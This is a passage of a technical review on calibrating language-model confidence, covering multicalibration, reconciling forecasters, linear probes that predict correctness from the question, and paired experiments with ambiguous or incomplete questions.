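The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book compares two worlds. It takes any input $x$ and any value, however absurd, such as 5,000 days. The second world is the same as the first except that, with a tiny probability $\epsilon$, a case has exactly the input $x$ and the value 5,000. In that world the true value at $x$ is always 5,000, so the set for $x$ must include 5,000 at least 90% of the time. But a sample of $n$ cases is the same in both worlds except with probability at most $n\epsilon$, so the set must include 5,000 almost as often in the first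 world.

Since $\epsilon$ can be as small as we like and 5,000 was arbitrary, the set for $x$ must include each possible value at least 90% of the time. The interval is then infinitely long at least 90% of the time. A method that ignores the data and returns every possible value with probability 0.9, and an empty set otherwise, would do as well. The result applies even if the actual population is simple and well behaved, because the guarantee has to hold for every other population too.

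Prompts are text, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but a similar argument does. If an input occurs with probability $q$, changing its true answer affects a sample of $n$ cases with probability at most $nq$. For a one-in-a-million input and 10,000 cases, $nq$ is 0.01. A method with the distribution-free guarantee would have to include each possible answer to that input at least 89% of the time. Many inputs with long chat histories are probably much rarer than one in a million.

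Weaker guarantees are still possible. One can divide the inputs into groups in advance and get 90% coverage in each, provided that each group has enough cases. One can also guarantee coverage for every group above a certain size without naming the groups. If each such group makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population, overall coverage of $1 - \alpha\delta$ keeps its error rate at or below $\alpha$, even if every failure falls in that group. For 90% coverage of a user who sends a millionth of all questions, this means overall coverage of 99.99999%, and even a finite interval then requires about ten million cases.

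For continuous inputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average interval length that is close to what this crude approach can achieve, so a cleverer method could not do much better. A useful guarantee for each user therefore needs further assumptions, such as that similar users have similar success rates.

### Multicalibration and its patching algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, ask for calibration in groups rather than for each individual. Confidence is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if

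$$E[Y \mid c, G] = c$$

for every group $G$ in the collection and every confidence value $c$ used in it, up to a small tolerance. The groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this is efficiently achievable for any collection of large groups, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

The algorithm looks for a group and a confidence value where the confidence differs from the frequency of correct answers. It then replaces the confidence with that frequency, a step called a patch, and repeats until no large gap remains. Suppose we have 400 graded answers, 100 each for British accountants, other British users, other accountants and everybody else. The model got 50 right for the British users who aren't accountants and 90 in each of the other three sets, perhaps because British accountants tend to name the country. The collection contains three groups: all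 users, British users and accountants. Every answer starts with a confidence of 0.80, which is correct on average.

| Patch | Group and its current confidence | Correct answers | New confidence | Brier score after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All users | 320 of 400 | 0.80 | 0.1600 |
| 1 | British users at 0.80 | 140 of 200 | 0.70 | 0.1550 |
| 2 | Accountants at 0.80 | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.1525 |
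| 3 | Accountants at 0.70 | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.1425 |
| 4 | British users at 0.70 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.1325 |
| 5 | All users at 0.80 | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.1300 |

Patch 1 improves the confidence for British users overall but worsens it for British accountants, whose true rate is 0.90. Patch 3 corrects this because accountants are also in the collection. Every patch lowers the Brier score by the square of the gap times the group's share of the answers, so the process has to end. If each patch closes a gap of at least 0.1 in at least a quarter of the answers, the score falls by at least 0.0025 each time. A score that starts at 0.16 therefore allows at most 64 patches.

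In this example the algorithm finds the right confidence for all four sets of users, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose the model had instead got 90 right for British accountants and for people in neither group, and 70 right in each of the other two sets. A flat 0.80 would then be calibrated for all users (320 of 400), for British users (160 of 200) and for accountants (160 of 200), so the algorithm would leave it unchanged, even though it is wrong by 0.10 for each of the four sets. We could add British accountants to the collection, but groups have less data as they get narrower, down to a single user.

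### When two forecasters disagree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, found a way to discover groups that nobody thought to include. In the last example, a second forecaster could give 1.00 to British accountants and people in neither group, and 0.60 to everyone else. This forecaster would be as accurate as the flat 0.80, with the same Brier score of 0.16, but the two would differ by 0.20 on every answer.

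Roth and colleagues use the forecasters' disagreements to define groups of answers. For the 200 answers where the second forecast is higher, the flat forecast implies that 160 are correct and the second implies 200, so at least one must be wrong. Here 180 are correct, so both are wrong, and a patch moves both to 0.90. For the other 200 answers, the flat forecast implies that 160 are correct and the second implies 120. The true number is 140, so both move to 0.70. The two forecasts now agree, and their Brier scores have fallen to 0.15.

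In general, one repeats the procedure until the forecasters agree on nearly all cases. This can't take very long, because every round lowers the squared error of at least one of them. So if two forecasters disagree substantially about many people, at least one of them can be improved. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complex the forecasters are.

The procedure guarantees agreement, but the agreed probabilities may still be wrong. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. Each day's probability of rain is 0.5 in the first world and either 0 or 1 in the second, but data about rain can't distinguish the two.

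The forecasters may still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine one such person, Kasey, in the last 1%. They suggest giving such cases more human attention or using the forecast that favours Kasey, which is practical because such people are rare. A company could likewise show the lower of two confidences when its estimators disagree about an answer. In their later paper, Roth and Tolbert conclude that statistical tools can largely resolve the reference class problem for predictions about many people but not for a prediction about one. These tools are useful to a company choosing between confidence estimators for a million users, but less useful to a user who wants to know whether 0.80 is right for them.

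### Random forecasts

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, obtain a guarantee for each individual by making the forecast random. In the refund example, a forecast would be a probability distribution over the number of days. Individual calibration requires that, in every case, the true number be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the forecast. If the true number is already fixed, it will always fall at the same percentile unless the forecast varies, so the forecaster randomizes the forecast.

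A useless forecaster can meet this requirement. Suppose a program draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1, then forecasts that the refund will arrive today with probability $r$ and will otherwise take more than a century. Any realistic number of days then falls at percentile $r$, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that trivial solutions exist for most tasks, and they also require forecasts to be sharp, meaning concentrated on a narrow range.

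The guarantee is of little use to one user on a single question, because the user sees one draw and the guarantee covers all the draws that might have occurred. Over many questions with a fresh draw each time, it does provide a form of per-user calibration, but so does the useless program. Two people who sent identical inputs could also get different forecasts purely by chance. Averaging many draws would remove this noise but, as Zhao and colleagues note, it would also destroy the individual calibration.

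### Does group calibration presuppose the right group?

Writers on algorithmic fairness often say that if risk scores are calibrated within groups, a score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024) objects in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that people belong to many groups. In the flat 0.80 example, the score is calibrated among British users but too low among British accountants. Anyone who says that it means 0.80 for a British accountant because it does for British users is assuming an answer to the reference class problem without arguing for it.

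Hu shows that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group, because the cases that an imperfect predictor gets wrong are themselves a group in which it is miscalibrated. This is a weaker objection to requiring calibration in every group than it looks, since nobody can identify such a group in advance, and both Dawid and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues restrict the groups that count. The objection about British accountants doesn't depend on Hu's argument, because a company could know in advance that a user is a British accountant and still have too few such users to estimate a success rate.

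Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that no reference class is uniquely right. On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a certain mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Other doctors might have described her differently.

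According to Höltgen, predictions are useful when they are calibrated over a finite set of cases that matter equally to the person deciding. Suppose a user acts on 100 answers with an average confidence of 0.9 and loses 20 units for each wrong one. If the confidence is calibrated over those 100 answers, exactly ten are wrong, so the user can foresee a total loss of 200 units without knowing which answers are wrong.

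This is a good answer to the philosophical worry, but it doesn't answer Hu's practical point. Somebody still has to choose the set of cases, and the choice depends on whose losses are at stake. A company that cares about total losses over all its users, and loses the same amount for every error, needs only marginal calibration, while an individual user needs calibration over their own questions.

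### Rerunning a prompt

Sam will either die this year or survive, and nobody can repeat the year to find out how often he would die. A researcher can, however, send a language model the same input a thousand times.

Dawid considers a student, Karl, who may fail a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk from his results in other exams, from other students' results in statistics, or from his own repeated attempts at this exam. For a language model, these correspond to the success rate on the user's other prompts, the rate for other users who send the same prompt, and the rate on reruns of this user's full input. The three rates generally differ. If Karl's attempts are exchangeable, information about other students and other exams wouldn't change the rate from his own attempts. Dawid still hesitates to call that rate Karl's true risk, because failing might damage his confidence and make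 him more likely to fail again. A language model doesn't have this problem if every run uses the same version and settings and keeps no memory of earlier runs.

If we know the right answer, we can measure the model's success rate on one prompt without choosing a reference class. If 700 of 1,000 runs are correct, the rate is 0.70, with a margin of error of about 0.03. But someone who knows the right answer doesn't need the model's confidence. For a new question, an estimator has to rely on results from similar prompts, and somebody has to decide which prompts are similar, which is the reference class problem again, applied to prompts instead of people. The 0.70 is also an average over all the answers the user might have received. The one they did receive may contain an obvious mistake that justifies much lower confidence.

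Running the model a million times on the tax question would measure very precisely how often it gives country A's date, but not which country the user meant. The system could estimate that from the user's earlier messages or from what other users meant, but somebody would again have to decide which messages or users are similar enough.

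## Experiments that predict correctness from the question alone

Researchers can use a trained predictor to decide which earlier questions resemble a new one. They train it on thousands of questions, each labeled with whether a model answered it correctly, to find the features of a question that go with success. The predictor can then produce a question-only confidence for questions it hasn't seen.

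In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, trained a language model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions and graded them. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added a small output unit to the model and trained it to predict the label at the end of the question, before the model had generated an answer. The best prediction for that question is 20/30, or about 0.67, so P(IK) estimates how often the model would succeed if it tried repeatedly.

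P(IK) worked well on trivia and partly carried over to other tasks, where it was poorly calibrated. The models are now old, and Kadavath and colleagues released no code for the method, as *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) points out. Later researchers have run similar experiments on open models.

### Linear probes

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token by a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, and theirs works as follows:

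1. Give the model a question and record the activations at the last token, before it generates anything.
2. Let the model answer, and grade the answer.
3. Average the activations over the questions it got right, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and over those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$.
4. Subtract to get a direction, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$.
5. Score a new question with activations $h$ by how far it lies along that direction from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two averages:

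$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^\top w}{\|w\|}$$

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then $w$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question at (4.5, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 0 × 4)/5 = 1.2. The score is positive, so the new question lies on the side of the questions the model got right.

The results show how well the probe's score ranks questions, but not whether it is calibrated, because the score is not a probability. Turning the score into a confidence would take a further step, such as fitting a curve to graded answers.

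Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probes on TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions. Training on 160 questions gave robust results, and training on 2,560 matched the full set of about 48,500. They compared the probes with a classifier that received only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, and with the confidence each model stated when asked. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models, where 0.5 is chance.

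| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same source as the training data) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
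| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. So when new questions resemble the training questions, their topic and wording predict correctness at least as well as what this simple probe can extract from inside the model. The probe did better on unfamiliar questions, coming first in 22 of 24 comparisons across the four middle rows.

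The probe may largely measure how familiar the model is with the subject. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring right answers included the birth years of Darwin and Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" usually had very low scores.

Transfer failed on GSM8K, where no method did much better than chance. Probes did reasonably well when trained and tested on the same kind of question, so the activations do hold some information about success in mathematics. It seems likely that transfer failed because the direction for knowing a fact differs from the direction for solving a problem.

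### Reasoning weakens the forecast

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems. One of the models was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model that gave one deterministic answer per problem. Before the model started its solution, a linear probe could predict whether the answer would be correct, with an average AUROC of 0.84 on mathematics.

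They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three settings for how much it reasons before answering. For each problem, they took the majority vote of five answers. The table shows the model's accuracy and the AUROC of three predictors: a linear probe, a small neural network that can combine activations in non-linear ways, and a text predictor based on the words in the problem.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words only |
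|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

As the model reasoned more, it solved more problems, but the linear probe got worse at predicting which ones it would solve. The non-linear probe reversed much of this decline at the high setting, so some of the information may remain in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

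These averages are less reliable than they appear because each gives equal weight to three test sets, one of which, from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. The model solved 93.3% of those at the high setting, so a third of each AUROC in the last row depends on two failures.

A larger test on 2,975 competition problems also showed a decline. The rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates fell from 0.58 at low reasoning to 0.40 at high reasoning for the linear probe, and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the non-linear one. This may be partly because a model that rarely fails has few differences in success rate to predict.

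A decline is to be expected, because activations recorded before the reasoning can't include what the model discovers or corrects along the way. The same activations were much better at predicting how hard students had found the problems, with correlations of at least 0.83 at every setting. At the higher settings, GPT-OSS-20B also wrote more on problems that are hard for people, even when it could solve them reliably. Leading systems now reason at length, so results from models that answer immediately probably overstate how well anyone could predict whether these systems will succeed.

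### Asking before the answer

Most users and many companies can't see a model's activations, but they can ask it to predict how well it will do. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) call their version of this answer-free confidence estimation. They give the model ten questions and ask how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. They ask for the answers in a separate prompt.

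The experiments covered three models from 2024 and nine sets of science questions. GPT-4o's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 23.2 percentage points when it was asked for the answer and its confidence together, and 13.2 with answer-free estimation. The improvement was greatest on hard questions. On expert chemistry, where GPT-4o answered just over a third of the questions correctly, the ECE fell from 48.5 to 16.1.

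The method could worsen calibration on easy questions. Llama-3-70B answered 90% of college biology questions correctly with or without it, but its ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 because the model became underconfident. Estimates from Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet varied little with difficulty, so much of their gain on hard questions may have come from giving lower estimates in general. GPT-4o's estimates followed difficulty more closely under the new method.

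The method also produces one number for ten questions, so a user who is told "seven out of ten" still doesn't know which three answers to check. Giving the model a persona in the prompt shifted the number but hardly changed accuracy, so the number doesn't depend only on the questions.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters how confident they were in their replies to trivia questions, both without an answer and after giving one. They measured how often the confidence correctly predicted success or failure. Seeing the answer raised this accuracy by about 9 percentage points for two models and by 5 and 1 points for two others, and lowered it by about 1 point for the remaining two. For two of the six, confidence without an answer predicted no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

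Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared confidence stated before and after answering in newer systems, including the closed models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before answering, these two had an average AUROC of 0.61 on both factual questions and mathematics, and 0.73 on logic. Confidence stated afterwards was better in nearly every setting, but usually only slightly. The largest gains were in mathematics, where writing out a solution can expose difficulties that aren't visible in the question. On logic, however, the two closed models' confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers better when stated beforehand.

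### Learning from past records

A model's own stated confidence doesn't take into account how it did on earlier questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) supplied that history by fine-tuning language models (training them further on a narrower task). Each training example contained a question, the name of the model that answered it and a grade. Some versions also included the answer. The fine-tuned model, called a correctness model, predicted "yes" or "no" for whether the answer was correct, and the probability of "yes" served as the confidence. A generalized correctness model learns from the records of several models, in this case eight.

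Most of the tests used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Xiao and colleagues varied the input to measure what each part contributed. The generalized model predicted success or failure with about 72% accuracy from the question alone, and 79% when it was also given the letter of the chosen option. Adding the full written response raised accuracy further, which suggests that the wording of an answer carries some information about whether it is correct.

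The answer helps partly because the correctness model can compare it with its own knowledge. For example, the correctness model may be able to identify option C as wrong, whatever the first model's record on similar questions. Confidence based on the answer therefore partly reflects a separate assessment of that answer, which question-only confidence can't do in the same way.

#### Does a model predict itself best?

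Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success. When the input included the answers, Qwen made better predictions about both models, probably because it had learned more of the right answers.

Without seeing the answers, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were about equally good at predicting whether Llama3-70B would be correct, with accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%. But Llama3-70B gets about 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "yes" would do about as well. Neither model showed much skill by this measure, so their tie is weak evidence against self-knowledge.

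Better evidence comes from smaller models and a more sensitive measure, although the predictors saw the answers. A Qwen3-8B model trained on its own record of correct and incorrect answers predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.835. Another copy, trained on the records of eight models, reached 0.867 on the same task. Training on other models' records helped more than extra training on the model's own record.

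Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues seem to disagree, because they interpret their probe's success on unfamiliar questions as a sign that activations contain information about the model's own competence. But they compared the model's activations with a general summary of the text, not with another capable model's activations. Both results would make sense if language models represented how hard a question is for models in general. Testing this would require training a probe on one model's activations to predict another model's success.

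#### Transfer to other models and questions

The generalized model transferred well to models outside its training data. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a correctness model trained on Phi-3-mini itself.

After training on MMLU, the predictor ranked answers to TriviaQA questions as well as a model trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. But its ECE was higher, at 0.105 against 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031. A predictor can therefore rank answers well on a new set of questions and still need outcome data from that set to calibrate its probabilities.

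### Future confidence distillation

Confidence after an answer tends to be better, but it requires generating the answer first. Kale measured the cost at 2.2 to 2.5 times that of an estimate from the question. Future confidence distillation tries to get some of the benefit at the lower cost, in two steps:

1. Train a probe on activations recorded after the model has answered, so that it predicts whether the answer is correct. Its output for each training question is a probability, such as 0.83.
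2. Train a second probe on activations recorded before the answer to reproduce that probability.

At the time of use, only the second probe is necessary. Kale tested the method on five open models and averaged the AUROC:

| Questions | Probe before answering | Distilled probe | Probe after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

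By these averages, distillation closed between 53% and 72% of the gap. Kale's own percentages range from 32% to 66%, possibly because they were averaged over models differently. The second probe has no more information about a new question than an ordinary probe. It probably does better because a training target of 0.83 is more informative than the label "correct", which might reflect a lucky answer.

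Kale also reports that distilled probes beat ordinary ones with as few as 25 training examples. That comparison favors the distilled probes, because the first probe had already learned from the full training set. Distilled probes transferred to new datasets of the same kind, but did much worse across different kinds, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total. This makes the probes easier to compare, but it also makes the calibration results less general, because confidence fitted to such a mixture would probably be too low for someone whose questions the model nearly always gets right.

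### What a success rate measures

A single graded answer is a noisy training target. If a model gets a question right in 60% of its attempts, the label will be 1 on some runs and 0 on others. Researchers can instead sample $K$ answers and train the predictor to match the share that are correct:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_k$$

The P(IK) experiments used this idea with 30 samples. For a true rate of 0.6, the standard error of $\hat{p}$ is 0.22 with five samples and 0.07 with 50. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 samples for their smaller models but only five for GPT-OSS-20B because of cost, so its measured success rates were much less precise.

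In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat predicting correctness from the question alone as a form of self-description, in which the model predicts its own future behaviour. They point out that sampling isn't enough, because the samples have to be graded by an outside source of truth rather than by the model.

The success rate depends on the question, the model and how answers are produced. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right in 60% of its attempts. Its chance of success is 60% with a single answer, 68% with a majority vote over five attempts, and 99% if success means at least one correct attempt in five, as in some programming tests. A confidence estimate trained to predict one of these rates would be wrong for the others, and it might need retraining whenever the company changes the model.

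*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) extends the target to inputs with missing information. They took medical cases and factual questions that require several steps, and gave the model different parts of the evidence for each. A frozen copy of the model answered each version repeatedly. They then trained another copy to match its confidence, before answering, to the frozen copy's success rate on that version. The confidence is the probability that the trained copy chooses to answer instead of asking for more information. Their loss, binary cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the confidence equals the true success rate.

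Suppose the model diagnoses a patient correctly in 90% of attempts with a blood test and in 30% without it. A confidence of 0.6 in both cases would be right on average but useless for deciding whether to order the test. Li and colleagues therefore also require that when the evidence changes, the confidence changes by as much as the success rate.

With Qwen3.8-27B, training reduced the Brier score on the factual questions from 0.182 to 0.092. Rescaling the original confidence alone reduced it to 0.123, so a large part of the gain came from correcting the overall level of confidence. The rest came from better distinguishing between different questions and different evidence, and the AUROC rose from 0.738 to 0.830.

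### When only the wording changes

The same requirement helps with paraphrases. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two wordings of one question, with success rates $p(x_1)$ and $p(x_2)$. The confidences should satisfy

$$c(x_2) - c(x_1) \approx p(x_2) - p(x_1)$$

A test that rewords questions has to measure accuracy as well as confidence. If the model answers two wordings of a question equally well, its confidence should be the same for both. But if a clumsy wording lowers the success rate from 0.8 to 0.6, the confidence should also fall by 0.2. An estimator that gave 0.7 to both would look robust, but it would be 0.1 too low for the first wording and 0.1 too high for the second.

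As noted above, Xia and colleagues and Kim and Kang tested different kinds of change and reached different results. Xu and colleagues tested answer-free estimation with GPT-4o by shuffling the questions and reducing each group from ten questions to five, and saw no substantial difference. These changes altered the layout of the prompt but not the wording of any question, so the result provides little evidence about paraphrase.

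Pres and colleagues suggest training models to give equivalent responses to equivalent inputs. If this worked, a single confidence estimate could apply to every wording of a question, but the model might also give the same wrong answer to every wording. They recommend combining this training with ordinary objectives, partly because a model could be consistent while giving unhelpful answers.

A question-only predictor can use differences in wording between users without any information about the users, because those differences are in the text. For example, one person may write clear questions while another writes vague ones.

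### One answer key for everybody

These experiments suggest that a probe trained on trivia might fail to rank questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly when a user sends mostly word problems, because that user is much like a new dataset. Even when the ranking still works, as it did when the generalized correctness model moved from MMLU to TriviaQA, the probabilities can be inaccurate until someone collects outcomes to correct them. The size of these errors for real users is uncertain, because benchmarks may differ from each other more than most people's questions do.

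The experiments can't show whether two people who send the same question should get different confidences. They use a fixed model and one answer key per question, and they include no users. This design guarantees that the prompt is enough to determine the right confidence and that the user's contribution is zero.

Suppose a benchmark listed "April 15" as the correct answer to the tax question, and a model gave this date every time. More samples, a better probe or a larger set of past records would only bring the confidence closer to 1, even for the person in Leeds.

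Li and colleagues come closer to the problem by removing information from the input, but each of their cases still has one correct answer. Withholding a patient's blood test changes the model's chance of identifying the disease, but not which disease the patient has. By contrast, a taxpayer's country changes which date is correct.

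## Paired experiments that remove context or change who is asking

A paired experiment gives a model two versions of the same question that differ in one respect, such as a missing name or an added sentence about the asker. Comparing each question with itself removes the effect of difficulty. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 95% of the time and a hard one 45% of the time, and leaving out a word lowers both rates by 10 points. The paired comparison shows a 10-point drop for each question. A researcher who compared complete easy questions with incomplete hard ones would find a 60-point gap, mostly due to difficulty. The same problem can arise with questions from real users, because people may leave out more when they ask about subjects they know little about.

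A paired experiment can also show whether confidence changes by as much as accuracy does. The last section applied that requirement to rewordings, whereas the two versions here differ in substance.

### Removing what the question is about

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each that left out the main person or thing it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They kept the same answer key for both versions. They put both to five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any replies.

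| | Complete question | No referent |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Model answered correctly | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Model answered wrongly | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Errors among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers that contained a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |
| Correct answers that contained a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |

About a third of the time, the models asked what the user meant, and otherwise they guessed. Because they asked so often, the share of all prompts that got a wrong answer fell slightly. But when they did answer, they were more likely to be wrong.

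The two error rates cover different sets of questions, since a model may ask for clarification on those it would have got wrong. A stricter comparison uses the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions. In 97 of these the model was right on the complete question and wrong on the short one, and in 20 the reverse, so accuracy was 16 percentage points lower on the short questions. The effect varied a lot between models. The error rate rose from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

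The service that ran the models returned no token probabilities, so Sadi and colleagues judged confidence from the wording of each reply, counting it as hedged if it contained a phrase such as "I think" or "might". Wrong answers contained a hedge about as often whether or not the referent was missing (22.3% and 27.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant). The rates in the table imply that the models hedged in about 14% of all attempted answers to complete questions and 22% of those to the short ones. But hedging also doubled among the correct answers, so it did little to help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Over all the factual answers, hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

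A more useful reply would have stated its assumption, as in "If you mean Geronimo, the Apache." Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to short questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

Both raters initially marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and their agreement was high because they made the same mistake. Sadi and colleagues found the problem before the analysis and relabelled 247 replies. They also found that 14 questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. Without those questions, the error rate rose from 34.1% to 48.8%, so the conclusion holds. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" and the low reasoning settings may have discouraged the models from asking for clarification, so commercial products could behave differently.

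The 52.0% error rate also depends on the answer key, which is written for a person who had the original referent in mind. The answer "Apache" is right for someone who meant Geronimo and wrong for someone who meant Sitting Bull, but the experiment includes only the first person.

### Ambiguous questions and uncertainty scores

Numerical scores have a similar weakness. Goloburda and colleagues tested their explanation for confident answers to ambiguous questions, described earlier, with 539 sets of three related questions. The first question has one correct answer, the second accepts any of several, and the third lacks a necessary detail. They ran 16 methods for estimating uncertainty on five models.

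Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which tracks the quality of the remaining answers as the most uncertain ones are discarded first. A score of 1 means the method discards answers in a perfect order, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

| Method | Complete questions | Complete and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.438 |
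| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods did worse on the mixture, and the best reached only 0.453. Goloburda and colleagues also plotted the distribution of scores for one model, Gemma-3-12b, and found that uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions it answered than on ordinary questions it got wrong. A threshold set to catch the model's ordinary mistakes would therefore miss many of its guesses on ambiguous questions. Stated confidence was the best method on the mixture for two of the models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B, so some models' stated confidence may reflect that a question is incomplete even when they answer it.

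Models in this experiment almost never asked for clarification, whereas those that Sadi and colleagues tested asked a third of the time. The wording may explain part of the difference. "This chief" plainly refers to somebody the user has not named, while Goloburda and colleagues aimed for ambiguous questions that sounded natural. The two experiments also tested different models, and several in the later experiment are newer.

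The two experiments also define correctness differently. Goloburda and colleagues count every direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, so the ideal confidence in such an answer is 0. Sadi and colleagues count a lucky guess as right, so the ideal average confidence is 0.48. Neither rule exactly fits a real user, for whom the guess is right or wrong depending on what they meant.

### Comparing answers across clarifications

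If a model settles on one reading, a researcher can make it consider others. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed the following method:

1. Have a model write several clarifications of the question.
2. Add each clarification to the question and collect the model's answers.
3. Average the answers over the clarifications.
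4. Divide the uncertainty of that average into disagreement between clarifications and uncertainty that remains within each one.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H$, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If $q_C$ is the distribution of answers under clarification $C$ and $\bar{q}$ is the average distribution, then

$$H(\bar{q}) = I(\text{answer}; C) + E_C\bigl[H(q_C)\bigr]$$

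The first term on the right is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification, and it measures how much the answer depends on what the user meant.

Hou and colleagues use the question "Who is the president of this country?" Suppose the model writes two clarifications, one for the United States and one for France, and gives each a weight of one half. Under either clarification, it names the current president with probability 0.9 and the previous one with probability 0.1. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Their average contains four names, with probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05, and has an entropy of 1.47 bits. The difference, exactly 1 bit, is the uncertainty about which country the user means.

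Without clarifications, the model might answer only for the United States, giving the American names probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Its entropy would be 0.47 bits, so the question would look as clear as one that named the country. A confidence number depends as much on the share of users who mean each country as on the list of possible countries. If half the users mean the United States and the model names the current American president 90% of the time, the chance of a correct answer is 0.45. If nine in ten mean the United States, it is 0.81. The formal analysis showed that a model cannot learn those shares from its own samples.

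The results depend on what the researcher varies. Hou and colleagues also tried changing the worked examples in ChatGPT's prompt without clarifying the question, and the resulting estimates of ambiguity barely differed between ambiguous and clear questions.

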